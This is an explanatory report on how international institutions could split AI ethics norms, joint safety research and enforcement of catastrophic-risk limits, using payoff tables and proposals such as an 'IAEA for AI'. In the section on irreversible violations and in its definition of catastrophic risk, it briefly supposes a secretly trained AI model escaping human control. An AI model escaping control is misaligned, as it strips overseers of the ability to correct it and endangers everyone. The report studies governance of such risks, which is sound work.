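# How international institutions could divide AI ethics norms, shared research and the enforcement of catastrophic-risk rules

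## The three tasks and the bodies that do them now

International AI governance is the effort to agree across borders on rules for building and using artificial intelligence, and to make sure people follow them. No single organisation is in charge, but several bodies already do parts of the work. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, counts forty-nine proposals for new ones. Many of the proposals assign different tasks to different bodies.

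The tasks are easiest to see through the example of one AI system. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from wide release because of its skill at cyberattacks. It later released a scaled-back version, Fable 5, to the public. The US government then used export controls to bar foreign nationals from the models, according to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that Anthropic complied by disabling both models worldwide. Two weeks later the US Commerce Department restored access to the most capable model for roughly a hundred American institutions, according to the former UN official Accascina (2026) in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*. The G7 Research Group, which follows the summits of seven large advanced economies, describes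 their leaders as shocked both by how exposed Mythos had shown their computer systems to be and by the American ban.

Such a model raises questions for each of the three tasks. Norm-setting covers whether the model treats people fairly and whether its maker discloses how it works. Shared research covers what is known about its dangers, and enforcement covers whether a company may build it at all.

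### Norms, research and enforcement

Norm-setting means agreeing on how developers and governments should behave. It usually produces soft law, meaning principles, standards or commitments that states or companies agree to but that do not legally bind them. A company that signs a transparency code and then ignores it risks embarrassment rather than a court case. Soft law is looser and harder to enforce than a treaty, but as *International AI Institutions* points out, it can still carry force, and states can agree on it while talks on stricter rules drag on.

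Shared research covers scientific assessment, in which an expert body summarises the evidence for governments, and joint research, in which several states fund, staff or carry out research or testing together. An assessment of Mythos, for example, would gather what existing tests had found about its hacking, while joint research would run new tests. The model for scientific assessment is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose motto is to be "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". It tells governments what researchers know about the climate and leaves them to decide what to do.

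Enforcement requires a binding rule, an obligation that a state accepts in law, usually by treaty. Suppose a treaty banned training very large models without an outside safety test. The other parties, or an agency acting for them, would have to check that each state was complying (verification). Somebody would have to judge whether a suspicious case was a violation, and somebody would have to impose consequences. Enforcement is this whole process, and a treaty can fail at any point in it.

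Enforcement proposals mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They are meant to address catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or lasting loss of human control over AI. Many refer to compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, often counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Rule-writers favor compute because they can count it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which a rule applies.

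Other writers divide the subject into more categories. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions, including giving poorer countries access to advanced systems and controlling inputs such as chips. *International AI Institutions* lists seven types of institution, including one for emergencies and one for distributing benefits, neither of which fits neatly under norms, research or enforcement. The three tasks also overlap. Ho and colleagues group safety standards with monitoring and control, which makes sense because an advisory standard can later become the text of a binding rule, and inspectors need a standard to inspect against.

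### The bodies that exist

The table lists the main international bodies working on AI as of December 2026, sorted by the task that takes up most of their effort.

| Task | Body | What it does on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Norms | UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency | Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021), with self-assessment tools for governments |
| Norms | OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies | AI Principles (2019); hosts the Global Partnership on AI |
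| Norms | G7 Hiroshima process | Voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI |
| Norms | Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU | Treaty on AI and human rights, not yet in force |
| Norms | ISO and IEC, two standards organisations | Voluntary technical standards |
| Norms | ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency | Annual AI for Good summit |
| Norms | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Yearly meeting of governments and others |
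| Scientific assessment | UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Yearly report by 40 experts |
| Joint research | Network of national AI safety and security institutes | Shared methods for testing advanced models |
| Enforcement | None | None |

Seven of the nine bodies work mainly on norms, partly because of their age. The OECD adopted its principles in May 2019, and the G20, a wider group of large economies, based its own on them a month later. UNESCO's Recommendation followed in 2021. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "first widely adopted global standard on AI ethics". The G7 addressed companies more directly. *The G7 summit missed an opportunity for progress on global AI governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) describes its Hiroshima code as voluntary guidelines on which leading AI companies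 agreed to report.

The Council of Europe is the exception because its convention is a treaty, which it presents as the first legally binding one on AI (Council of Europe, 2026). In practice, though, the convention belongs with the norms. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, which the European Union deposited in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, three of them from the Council's own member states. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) notes that even then the conference of its parties would be neither a court nor a sanctioning authority. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the convention's exemptions for most private-sector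 activity to limit its effect, and private companies build the frontier models.

The General Assembly created the newer research bodies, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, in August 2025. They appeared in public together in Geneva in July 2026, when the panel released its preliminary report. Their founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives them narrow mandates. The panel writes one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and may add shorter thematic briefs. The Dialogue is a platform for discussion that meets for at most two days a year. Neither may cover military AI, so a good share of the most dangerous uses fall outside their scope.

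Joint research falls to a network that governments set up in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding mission statement, which the Government of Canada published, promised work on research, testing and guidance, including joint testing exercises. In December 2025 the members dropped the word "safety" and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a change that the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The network has ten members, among them the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, but not China. Its first guidance document, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced from a meeting in Seoul, gives outside testers advice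 on matters such as choosing benchmarks and making results comparable. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, the British member.)

### What no international body does

No worldwide body inspects AI developers or can stop a training run, the long computation that produces a model. In July 2026, Accascina looked for a multilateral organisation with technical staff who could examine a laboratory's work, and for any multilateral arrangement to evaluate training runs, and found neither. *Global Governance of AI*, an online map of existing initiatives by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, has no entries under compliance or emergency response. The map is slightly out of date, since it lists the UN panel as still to come, but neither the panel nor the Dialogue has compliance or emergency-response powers.

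Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the companies that develop them. Each answers to its own government. A state without such an institute may not see the results, and it has to take any it does see on trust.

The European Union comes closest to an exception. Its AI Act is binding law, and when the EU ratified the Council of Europe convention, it declared that it would apply the treaty to private companies through that Act (the Dutch Treaty Database reproduces the declaration). But the declaration covers only companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU, so it provides no assurance about a model that a company trains in California and keeps for itself.

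When a frontier model is stopped, a national government does it, as with Mythos and Fable 5. The US government decided on the suspension and on who regained access, using export controls, which restrict who may receive a product. Export controls are also the main way states limit the inputs to AI. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands were blocking the sale to China of certain AI chips and the equipment to make them. These measures are a kind of enforcement, and some have severe effects, but they are not based on a rule that the affected states agreed to.

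### How the question arose, 2018 to 2023

The debate over who should do what began with a plan for a single body. On 7 June 2018 Canada and France announced that they wanted an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, modelled on the IPCC. That December they presented its mandate at a G7 conference, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). The mandate, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, combined two tasks. The panel would write reports and assessments at its members' request, and it would also "guide AI policy development". Its suggested themes included data and privacy, trust, the future of work and equity, but not catastrophic risk.

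Six of the G7 countries backed the plan, but the United States refused. Simonite (2020) reports the American reasons in *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*, written for WIRED. Lynne Parker, then the US deputy chief technology officer, feared that the group would be "too heavy-handed" and would duplicate the OECD, whose principles the United States had already endorsed and did not find too restrictive. The panel looked to Washington like the beginning of regulation, even though its advice would have bound no state and it would have had no means of regulating companies.

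The United States agreed to join the panel in May 2020, partly to keep China from gaining influence over the rules, but on condition that the panel's role be narrower. Michael Kratsios, then the White House's chief technology officer, said that he and his colleagues had worked to make clear that the body "would not be a standard-setting or policymaking body", as Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020) reported. By then the panel had become the Global Partnership on AI, hosted by the OECD. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) attributes the new name to American membership and the Trump administration's dislike of any echo of the climate panel. But Simonite was already using the new name in January 2020, when the United States was still refusing to join, so if the change was a concession, the other countries made it before the United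 States agreed to join.

The Partnership grew from 15 founding members to 29 countries in four years, but it never settled what it was for. According to Brookings, experts joined expecting to recommend policy, but governments, including the American and some large European ones, insisted that policy was their own business and wanted practical tools instead. Two centres, in Montreal and Paris, ran all the substantive work, so other members felt little ownership of it and had no easy way to fund it. The founders had attracted members by promising that contributions would be small or voluntary, so funding was uncertain and staff kept leaving. Meanwhile, the OECD produced the practical material, including a definition of AI and a scheme for classifying it. In July 2024 the OECD announced that the Partnership would merge with its own AI work.

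By then the debate had shifted to a much stronger kind of institution. In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is the UN's nuclear inspectorate, and its staff work inside the facilities that handle nuclear material. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) describes an authority that could inspect AI systems, require audits, test whether developers meet safety standards and restrict how widely they deploy a model. It would cover only projects above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute, and would find them with the help of data on compute and energy use. Companies might first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could follow.

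In the same text, OpenAI also says the agency should deal only with existential risk, the danger that AI ends or permanently cripples humanity, and leave ethical questions such as "defining what an AI should be allowed to say" to individual countries. This position is coherent, but it also suited the company. OpenAI judged the risks of the systems then on sale to be in line with those of other internet technologies, so the agency would not have covered the company's own 2023 products.

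A few weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that he would be "favourable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS. The United States is the most important of those states, and in September 2025 Kratsios, back in government as head of the White House science office, told a UN debate that it would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI, according to Axios (2025). A year later one of the candidates to succeed Guterres was calling for AI rules like those for nuclear weapons, as AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reports, but no government had yet set up an agency to apply them.

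## Why norms, research and enforcement need different kinds of cooperation

An agreement between states is harder to keep when a state has more to gain by breaking it. A state that abandons a shared reporting format mostly inconveniences itself, but one that secretly trains a forbidden model may gain an advantage over states that comply. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows this difference with payoff tables, which list what each side gets from every combination of choices. The numbers are usually illustrative, and their order matters most.

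### Shared standards

Suppose two states each need a format for reporting serious AI incidents, and either of two formats would work. In each cell, the first number is State 1's payoff and the second is State 2's.

| | State 2 uses format A | State 2 uses format B |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 uses format A** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **State 1 uses format B** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Once both states use format A, a state that switches alone lowers its own payoff from 3 to 1, so neither needs to inspect or threaten the other. Economists call this a coordination game. The only difficulty is agreeing on a format at the start, and a published standard is often enough for that.

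Mismatched rules hurt AI developers. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for technical protocols like those of the standards body ISO, notes that one jurisdiction may class a system as low-risk and another as high-risk, so the developer has to repeat its assessments and may struggle to sell across the border. Ho and colleagues add that companies may refuse to export to countries with unsuitable rules. According to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), the G7 leaders promised in 2024 to do more work on interoperability, meaning rules that fit together without being identical, and accepted that each country's policies might differ. Such a promise can do some good without an enforcement clause, because a government that ignores it mainly raises costs for its own companies.

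### Safety research

A public good is something everyone can use, whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use does not leave less for others. A published method for testing whether a model deceives its users is close to a public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting problem as free-riding, in which states and companies underinvest in safety because they can benefit from what others spend.

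A testing project might cost 40 and be worth 10 to each of ten states. The total benefit is 100, so the project is worth doing. But a state that paid for it alone would spend 40 to get 10. If all ten split the bill, each pays 4 and comes out 6 ahead. The table shows the payoff to one state.

| | The other nine fund the project | The other nine do not |
|---|---|---|
| **This state pays** | 6 | −30 |
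| **This state does not pay** | 10 | 0 |

This state is better off keeping its money whatever the others do. If all ten reason the same way, nobody funds the project.

The states can solve this problem without inspectors, though they need somebody to collect the money and run the project. Five states could split the bill at 8 each and still gain 2 apiece, even if the other five paid nothing. Or all ten could agree that the project starts only when everyone has pledged 4. A state that holds out then gets 0 instead of 6, so it has a reason to pledge.

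*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies usually do too little safety research, especially exploratory research, because it has large upfront costs and its benefits spill over to competitors. It favours public grants, and suggests that compulsory insurance could also push AI companies into funding research jointly. But more research would not be enough. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of what AI researchers from many countries agree on, notes that researchers had predicted some prominent incidents of the past year and had known for years how to mitigate them. Market incentives did not get companies to use that knowledge.

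Some safety research also doesn't fit the definition of a public good well. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish work that states can share fairly safely, such as testing protocols, incident-response plans and shutdown mechanisms, from work that also makes AI more capable. Their examples of the second kind include improvements in reliability and scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check directly. A government that publishes such work may help a rival's military, so it has a reason to keep the results secret even after paying for them.

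### Limits on dangerous AI

Now suppose that two states have agreed not to train models above some compute threshold.

| | State 2 keeps the limit | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **State 1 races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

State 1 does better by racing whether State 2 keeps the limit (5 against 3) or races (1 against 0). The same is true for State 2, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both kept the limit. This is the prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) explains the temptation to race by assuming that a state cares about its AI capability relative to its rival's. A state that slows down alone to make its systems safer becomes less secure at once, while the danger it avoids lies in the future. The treaty economist Barrett (1999) points out that if the game is played only once, states cannot secure the collective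 good without a central authority.

Repetition can rescue the agreement. Suppose the states face the same choice every year, and that if one catches the other cheating, restraint ends and both race from then on. Five quantities decide whether a state keeps the limit:

- T is its payoff from cheating while the other state holds back.
- R is its payoff from mutual restraint.
- P is its payoff from mutual racing.
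- d is the weight it gives to the next period. If d is 0.9, a payoff next year counts for nine-tenths of the same payoff now.
- q is the chance per period that the other state catches a cheat.

A state that cheats once gains T − R in that period. If the other state catches it, it gets P instead of R in every later period, a loss of R − P each time. The first of these losses counts for d(R − P) today, the next for d²(R − P), and so on, and the whole series adds up to d(R − P) / (1 − d). The state suffers this loss with probability q. Restraint therefore holds if

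q × d(R − P) / (1 − d) ≥ T − R

or, rearranged,

**q ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / (d(R − P))**

The same condition covers a state that plans to cheat year after year, because each new year presents it with the same choice.

With R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, a government that is caught loses 18. If T = 5, cheating gains only 2, so q must be at least 2/18, or 0.11, to deter cheating. If T = 20, cheating gains 17 and q must be at least 0.94. If T is above 21, even certain detection is not enough. A less patient government, with d = 0.5, loses only 2 if caught, so with T = 5 it will comply only if detection is certain.

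A one-in-nine chance of detection can therefore protect a limit that is not very tempting to break, while a very tempting one needs nearly perfect detection. This is why the details of a limit matter. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which looks at safeguards built into AI chips, compares possible agreements by how much each would raise the first defector's chance of winning the race. A smaller increase means a smaller T. The paper also notes that an agreement is more stable the more it reduces the risk of catastrophe, which means a larger R in the formula.

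The formula leaves some things out, most obviously false alarms. If one state wrongly accuses the other, restraint ends even though nobody cheated.

### When one violation cannot be undone

The formula also assumes that a state caught cheating goes back to racing on equal terms. That is reasonable for a tariff, because the other side can retaliate the next year. It is much less reasonable if cheating once gives a state a permanent lead, or if a secretly trained model escapes human control, because there may then be no later chance to punish the cheater.

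A small change to the model shows the effect. Suppose a cheat who goes unnoticed long enough gets T in every period from then on, and a cheat whom the other state catches in time gets P. Cheating then yields qP + (1 − q)T per period on average, against R for restraint, so restraint holds if

**q ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)**

With T = 5, the required chance of detection rises from 0.11 to 0.5. It no longer depends on d, the weight on the future, so patience no longer helps. q now means the chance of catching the cheat before it is too late, whereas in the ordinary repeated game detection after the fact was enough.

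The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works through a fuller version for two AI powers, one of them six months behind the other. Both pause work on more capable models and continue their safety research. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each, mutual racing 1.0 and a successful breakout (a secret advance that the other side does not answer in time) 3.2. To make cheating unattractive on average, the chance of timely detection must then be at least 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%. At that level, a state that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, and its success could be catastrophic for everyone else.

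The time available to detect a violation also shrinks. At the start of the pause, the weaker power would need 12 months to catch up with the stronger one in secret, partly because it learns from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. But both sides keep adding compute during the pause, so the weaker power could catch up in 8.6 months after a year of compliance and in 5.7 months after two years, even though neither side's models have improved. A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring, and neither state will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement. In Gan's main example, monitoring costs reach that limit after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, the agreement lasts 11 months instead of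 19, which is an argument for limiting new data centres as well as training runs.

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The finding that the time to respond shrinks is more reliable. Gan tries several other assumptions, such as rivals closer in compute or a leader with more at stake, and in every case with any time to respond, less remains after two years than at the start. Closer rivals are the hardest case, because a follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months.

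Gan also finds a problem with racing as a punishment. The main example assumes fairly mild risks, but in the scenario that supplies the model's pace of AI development, an immediate race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that level the leader would rather let the rival get ahead than start racing again. The rival can work this out, so the threat does not deter it, however good the monitoring is. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research during the pause have made a race survivable enough. Racing is therefore a less useful threat when it is more dangerous, which increases an agreement's need for some other penalty.

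### Best, total and weakest effort

So far a public good has meant a pot of money that everyone pays into, but Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that contributions can combine in other ways. Suppose three states put in efforts of 2, 5 and 9. The result is 16 if the total counts, 9 if only the best effort counts, and 2 if everything depends on the weakest.

A state's temptation to free-ride depends on the type of public good. It can free-ride on a best-shot good if another state provides it, but its shortfall on a weakest-link good lowers the result for everyone, including itself. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in the laboratory and found the least free-riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods, as the theory predicts.

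Barrett applies the distinction to states, using examples presented in Carnegie Council's *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Deflecting an asteroid takes one successful effort, and any state that could do it would have every reason to. Limiting climate change depends on total global emissions. Eradicating polio depends on the last country that still has it. Barrett also includes international time, a coordination game of the kind described above.

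Blomquist and colleagues sort AI safety in the same way. A breakthrough in formal verification (proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified) would be a best-shot good, which suggests concentrating money and talent. A sufficiently rich state might pay for it alone. In the example of the ten states, one that gained 50 from the project would be willing to spend 40 on it, and the other nine would also benefit. Standards for assessing safety depend on total effort, because many states need to take part and developers could otherwise move to a country without the standards. Basic oversight of AI development is a weakest-link good, because an unsafe system built in one country can harm all the others.

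Limiting catastrophic AI is also a weakest-link problem, but a country can gain from lax AI rules in a way it can't from polio. Countries that still have polio usually lack the means to get rid of it, so others can help by paying for vaccines. A country with lax AI rules may lack skilled regulators, and then help is the right answer. But it may also be lax on purpose, to attract developers or to get ahead, and training its regulators will not change that. The laboratory results don't offer reassurance here either, because nobody in those games profited from being the weakest link.

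There are few possible weak links for now, because few countries have the compute to build frontier models, but the number may grow. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. A capability that only a few companies can afford today could become affordable to many more before a treaty on it takes effect.

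Many real cases lie between the extremes. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) describes "weaker-link" goods, for which the lowest effort matters most, and "better-shot" goods, for which the highest matters most. In both, the other efforts still count. Tracking AI incidents is probably one of these intermediate cases, because a country that reports nothing leaves a gap but other countries' reports are still useful.

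### Where the neat mapping fails

In general, norms pose a coordination problem, research is a public good, and limits create a prisoner's dilemma, though there are exceptions.

Rules against bias are the clearest example. Suppose a state requires companies to test hiring software for discrimination. Testing costs money, so some companies may move to a neighbouring state that does not require it. Each state then has a reason to weaken its rule, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The United Nations University warns of such a "regulatory race to the bottom". The stakes in any one round are lower, though, because a state that loses a few software companies can change its rule the next year. This is much closer to the case with T = 5 than to an irreversible breakout.

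States may not need the same bias rules. The Bennett School's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026) argues that different institutions can reach similar results. It contrasts the EU, which relies on legal compliance to reduce bias, with the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN, which uses more flexible methods. If the report is right, states can leave each other a good deal of freedom on bias without losing much.

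Standards also cause problems, because states usually care more about which one is chosen than they do in the first table. Suppose State 1's companies developed format A and State 2's developed format B.

| | State 2 uses format A | State 2 uses format B |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 uses format A** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **State 1 uses format B** | 1, 1 | 2, 4 |

Both states still want to agree, and neither would leave an agreement once it was made. But each wants the other to give way, and they may argue for years. The side that gives way can be worse off than this table suggests. *Position* warns that standards meant to promote safety may strengthen the companies that already dominate the market and shut out small firms and firms from poorer countries, which have less money for compliance. Lancieri, in *AI regulation*, likewise describes how countries and companies use AI rules to protect their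 own interests. A body that sets voluntary standards may therefore need no inspectors, but it needs a process that the losing side will accept.

Some governments may not see limiting dangerous AI as a dilemma at all. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players who both develop AI unsafely earn 2 each per round, while two who both develop it safely earn 1 each. Without a risk of disaster, both players would prefer to race. Over the whole game, two consistently safe players expect 59 each, while two consistently unsafe ones expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Safe development is therefore better for both players only if the risk of disaster is above about 13%. A government that believes the real risk is far lower will see little point in a treaty, and better inspections will not change its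 mind. Better evidence about the risk might, so scientific assessment can matter to enforcement even though it is not binding.

Joint research can help enforcement too. In one version of Gan's model, the two powers also commit to matching safety research and let each other verify it. This makes keeping the agreement safer and therefore more valuable, so the pause holds for about 25 months instead of 19.

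### Which policy areas gain most from international action

These models explain why cooperation is hard, but a government also has to decide which problems are worth taking to an international body. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, offer a way to choose. They look for four factors that give states a reason to act together:

- Cross-border externalities: what happens in one country harms or benefits others.
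- Regulatory arbitrage: companies can escape strict rules by moving.
- Uneven governance capacity: some states cannot regulate well on their own.
- Interoperability: incompatible rules cause costs or weaken safety measures.

They then apply the four factors to nine policy areas.

| Policy area | What it involves | Benefit of international action |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-provider oversight | Rules for companies that supply computing power | Strong |
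| Content provenance | Showing where a text, image or video came from | Strong |
| Model evaluations | Testing what models can do and how they behave | Strong |
| Incident monitoring | Collecting reports of harm and near misses | Strong |
| Risk management protocols | Procedures for finding and reducing risks | Strong |
| Data privacy | Protecting personal data | Lower or mixed |
| Data provenance | Recording where training data came from | Lower or mixed |
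| Chip distribution | Deciding who gets AI chips | Lower or mixed |
| Bias mitigation | Reducing unfair treatment by AI systems | Lower or mixed |

The rating for bias mitigation fits the argument that states can fight bias in different ways. It is also awkward for the existing international bodies, which work mostly on ethical norms that usually include fairness. But it is not a case against norm-setting in general, because voluntary standards could cover much of content provenance and incident monitoring, which are largely about transparency.

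Chip distribution is more surprising, because export controls on chips are among the strongest tools governments now have. This may be because the few countries that control the supply can already act without a wider agreement.

*What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, the Centre for Future Generations' summary of the study it helped produce, concludes that states should handle the four weaker areas nationally or with less international involvement. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert evidence review written for governments, describes the same four problems but adds that international coordination limits national sovereignty, leaves less room for regulatory experiments and can involve very long negotiations.

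The ratings measure how much states would benefit from acting together, not how likely they are to keep an agreement. Incident monitoring and compute-provider oversight both rate as strong. But a state gains little if it stops reporting incidents, while it might gain a decisive lead if it lets a secret training run get past its compute providers. An agreement on compute would therefore need far better detection.

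## The main proposals for dividing the work

Most proposals for an international AI institution leave its design vague, according to *International AI Institutions*, the 2023 review by Maas and Villalobos. The review sorts forty-nine proposals into seven models: scientific consensus, norm-setting, policy coordination, enforcement, emergency response, joint research and the distribution of benefits. Maas and Villalobos raise basic questions that remain open, such as whether members would decide by consensus or by majority, whether an informal club could be enough at first, and how a body would update its mandate as AI changed.

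Many of the proposals concern enforcement, often through an "IAEA for AI". On norms, writers mostly want to add AI to the agenda of existing bodies such as the G20 or ISO rather than create a new one. Few have proposed anything for emergencies. Some proposals specify procedures. Gutierrez, for example, wants a forum of states that decides by supermajority, a secretariat that can issue alerts like Interpol's red notices, and an arbitration board where states and AI developers can bring complaints.

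The better-known schemes differ most over who should be at the centre. Some rely on the United Nations and others on an agreement between the United States and China. A 2026 plan by the head of Google DeepMind starts with the United States alone.

### Schemes built around the United Nations

One of the earliest full designs came from researchers at Cambridge and Oxford who were advising a UN panel on digital cooperation. Kemp, Cihon and colleagues (2019), in *A Proposal for International AI Governance*, wanted a single regime under the UN and suggested three components for it:

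- A legal coordinator would bring together the AI work already under way in separate treaties and agencies, such as those for shipping and road traffic. It would also prompt states to negotiate new treaties on neglected subjects.
- An Intergovernmental Panel on AI would measure and forecast AI's progress and effects. It would publish an assessment every three years, with quicker reports on special issues.
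- A UN AI Research Organisation would use government money to build AI for public purposes, such as the UN's development goals. Its secondary task would be basic research on AI techniques in the safest possible environment.

The model for the coordinator is the UN Environment Programme, which brought existing environmental agreements into line with each other and helped create the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. The programme could not force any state to join that convention. An AI coordinator would also lack that power, so it could get a binding rule only by persuading states to write one.

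Kemp and colleagues would give votes to states and to other groups with a stake in AI, much as the International Labour Organization gives votes to employers and workers. Members would review the regime's principles every three years, which already looks slow, since the scientific panel that the UN eventually created has to report every year. The larger weakness is that none of the three bodies would inspect developers or penalise anyone, even though the dangers listed in the proposal range from algorithmic bias to catastrophic damage by a human-level AI.

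In 2023, Secretary-General Guterres appointed thirty-nine experts to the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI. Their interim report of December 2023 lists seven functions, ordered from least to most demanding in the kind of institution they would need. The first is assessing where AI is heading. The next four are making national rules compatible, agreeing on standards, supporting beneficial uses, and pooling talent, data and computing power. The sixth is monitoring risks and coordinating emergency responses, and the seventh is setting binding norms and checking compliance.

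Governments could start small by following this order, since those that cannot agree on inspections may still agree on a panel of experts. But the functions that are hardest to set up may also be urgent, and an institution that begins with easy work can take decades to get to them. *International AI Institutions* cites critics who make this point about the IAEA. The agency took a leading role in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons only in 1968, eleven years after its founding, and gained stronger verification powers in 1997.

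The advisory body's final report, in September 2024, mostly recommended ways to carry out the less demanding functions. The experts proposed a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network for building expertise in poorer countries, a global fund, a framework for data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. They considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one for the time being. They said states might need an institution with powers to verify and enforce if the risks became more serious. The General Assembly has since created the panel and the dialogue.

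The interim report did not settle how closely the various bodies should be linked. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, notes that the report presumed there would be several. The paper predicts a regime complex, a set of overlapping bodies with none in charge of the rest. This complex would have four functions: building scientific understanding, setting norms and standards, sharing AI's benefits, and protecting collective security.

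Membership would vary by function. Some bodies might include all states, others only a small group of like-minded states, and a few might admit technology companies as formal members. The paper also acknowledges that such a system can leave gaps and duplicate work, and that governments unhappy with one body can turn to another.

### Four institutions for eight functions

Ho and colleagues began with functions and then asked which of them belonged together. Four of their eight functions concern science and technology: conducting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and giving people access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. They group these functions into four institutions:

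- A Commission on Frontier AI would assess evidence for governments, as the IPCC does for climate change.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards and help countries apply them. It might also monitor compliance and control inputs.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced AI systems and distribute them, especially to people whom commercial developers serve badly. It would be a partnership between governments and companies, like the vaccine alliance Gavi.
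- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the compute and access to models that they need for safety research. It would resemble CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, but with companies and civil society taking part as well as governments.

Ho and colleagues group the functions this way because those within each institution support one another and because existing organisations already combine them in similar ways. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), for instance, sets standards for aviation, helps countries meet them and checks whether national regulators have adopted them. Ho and colleagues want the Commission to have more distance from politics, with a buffer between its experts and policymakers, whose economic and political interests may pull the findings in different directions.

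The Governance Organization would combine functions that serve different objectives. Ho and colleagues judge that setting standards and supporting their implementation would help harmonise national regulation, but not manage geopolitical risks such as the temptation to race. They judge the reverse for monitoring compliance and controlling inputs. They say the organisation's emphasis should depend on the problem it faces, which would allow it to start with standards and add inspections later if they are needed.

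Membership is also flexible. The Commission would ideally have broad geographic representation. The Safety Project would probably start with governments and companies already worried about frontier risks, such as those in the United States and Britain, and add others later. For the Governance Organization, Ho and colleagues think broad membership matters when long-term consensus is important, but a smaller group of frontier AI states might have to deal with urgent risks first. The Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes.

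Very little in the scheme is binding from the start. Monitoring could range from self-reporting by countries to inspections of large data centres. Ho and colleagues focus on incentives to join rather than penalties. States might have to take part to get the Collaborative's technology or access to computing resources. States might also refuse to import AI from countries that the Governance Organization had not certified, much as they can close their airspace to flights from places without ICAO certification.

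Robert Trager, who helped write that proposal, later developed a more specific version with other colleagues, according to *International AI Institutions*. Their International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions. Each state would set up its own regulator, which would reduce the risk of foreign inspectors stealing trade secrets. Certified states would put up trade barriers against uncertified ones and against countries whose supply chains included AI from uncertified places. The barriers would give reluctant states a clear reason to join, but this depends on the certified states having a market that the others cannot do without.

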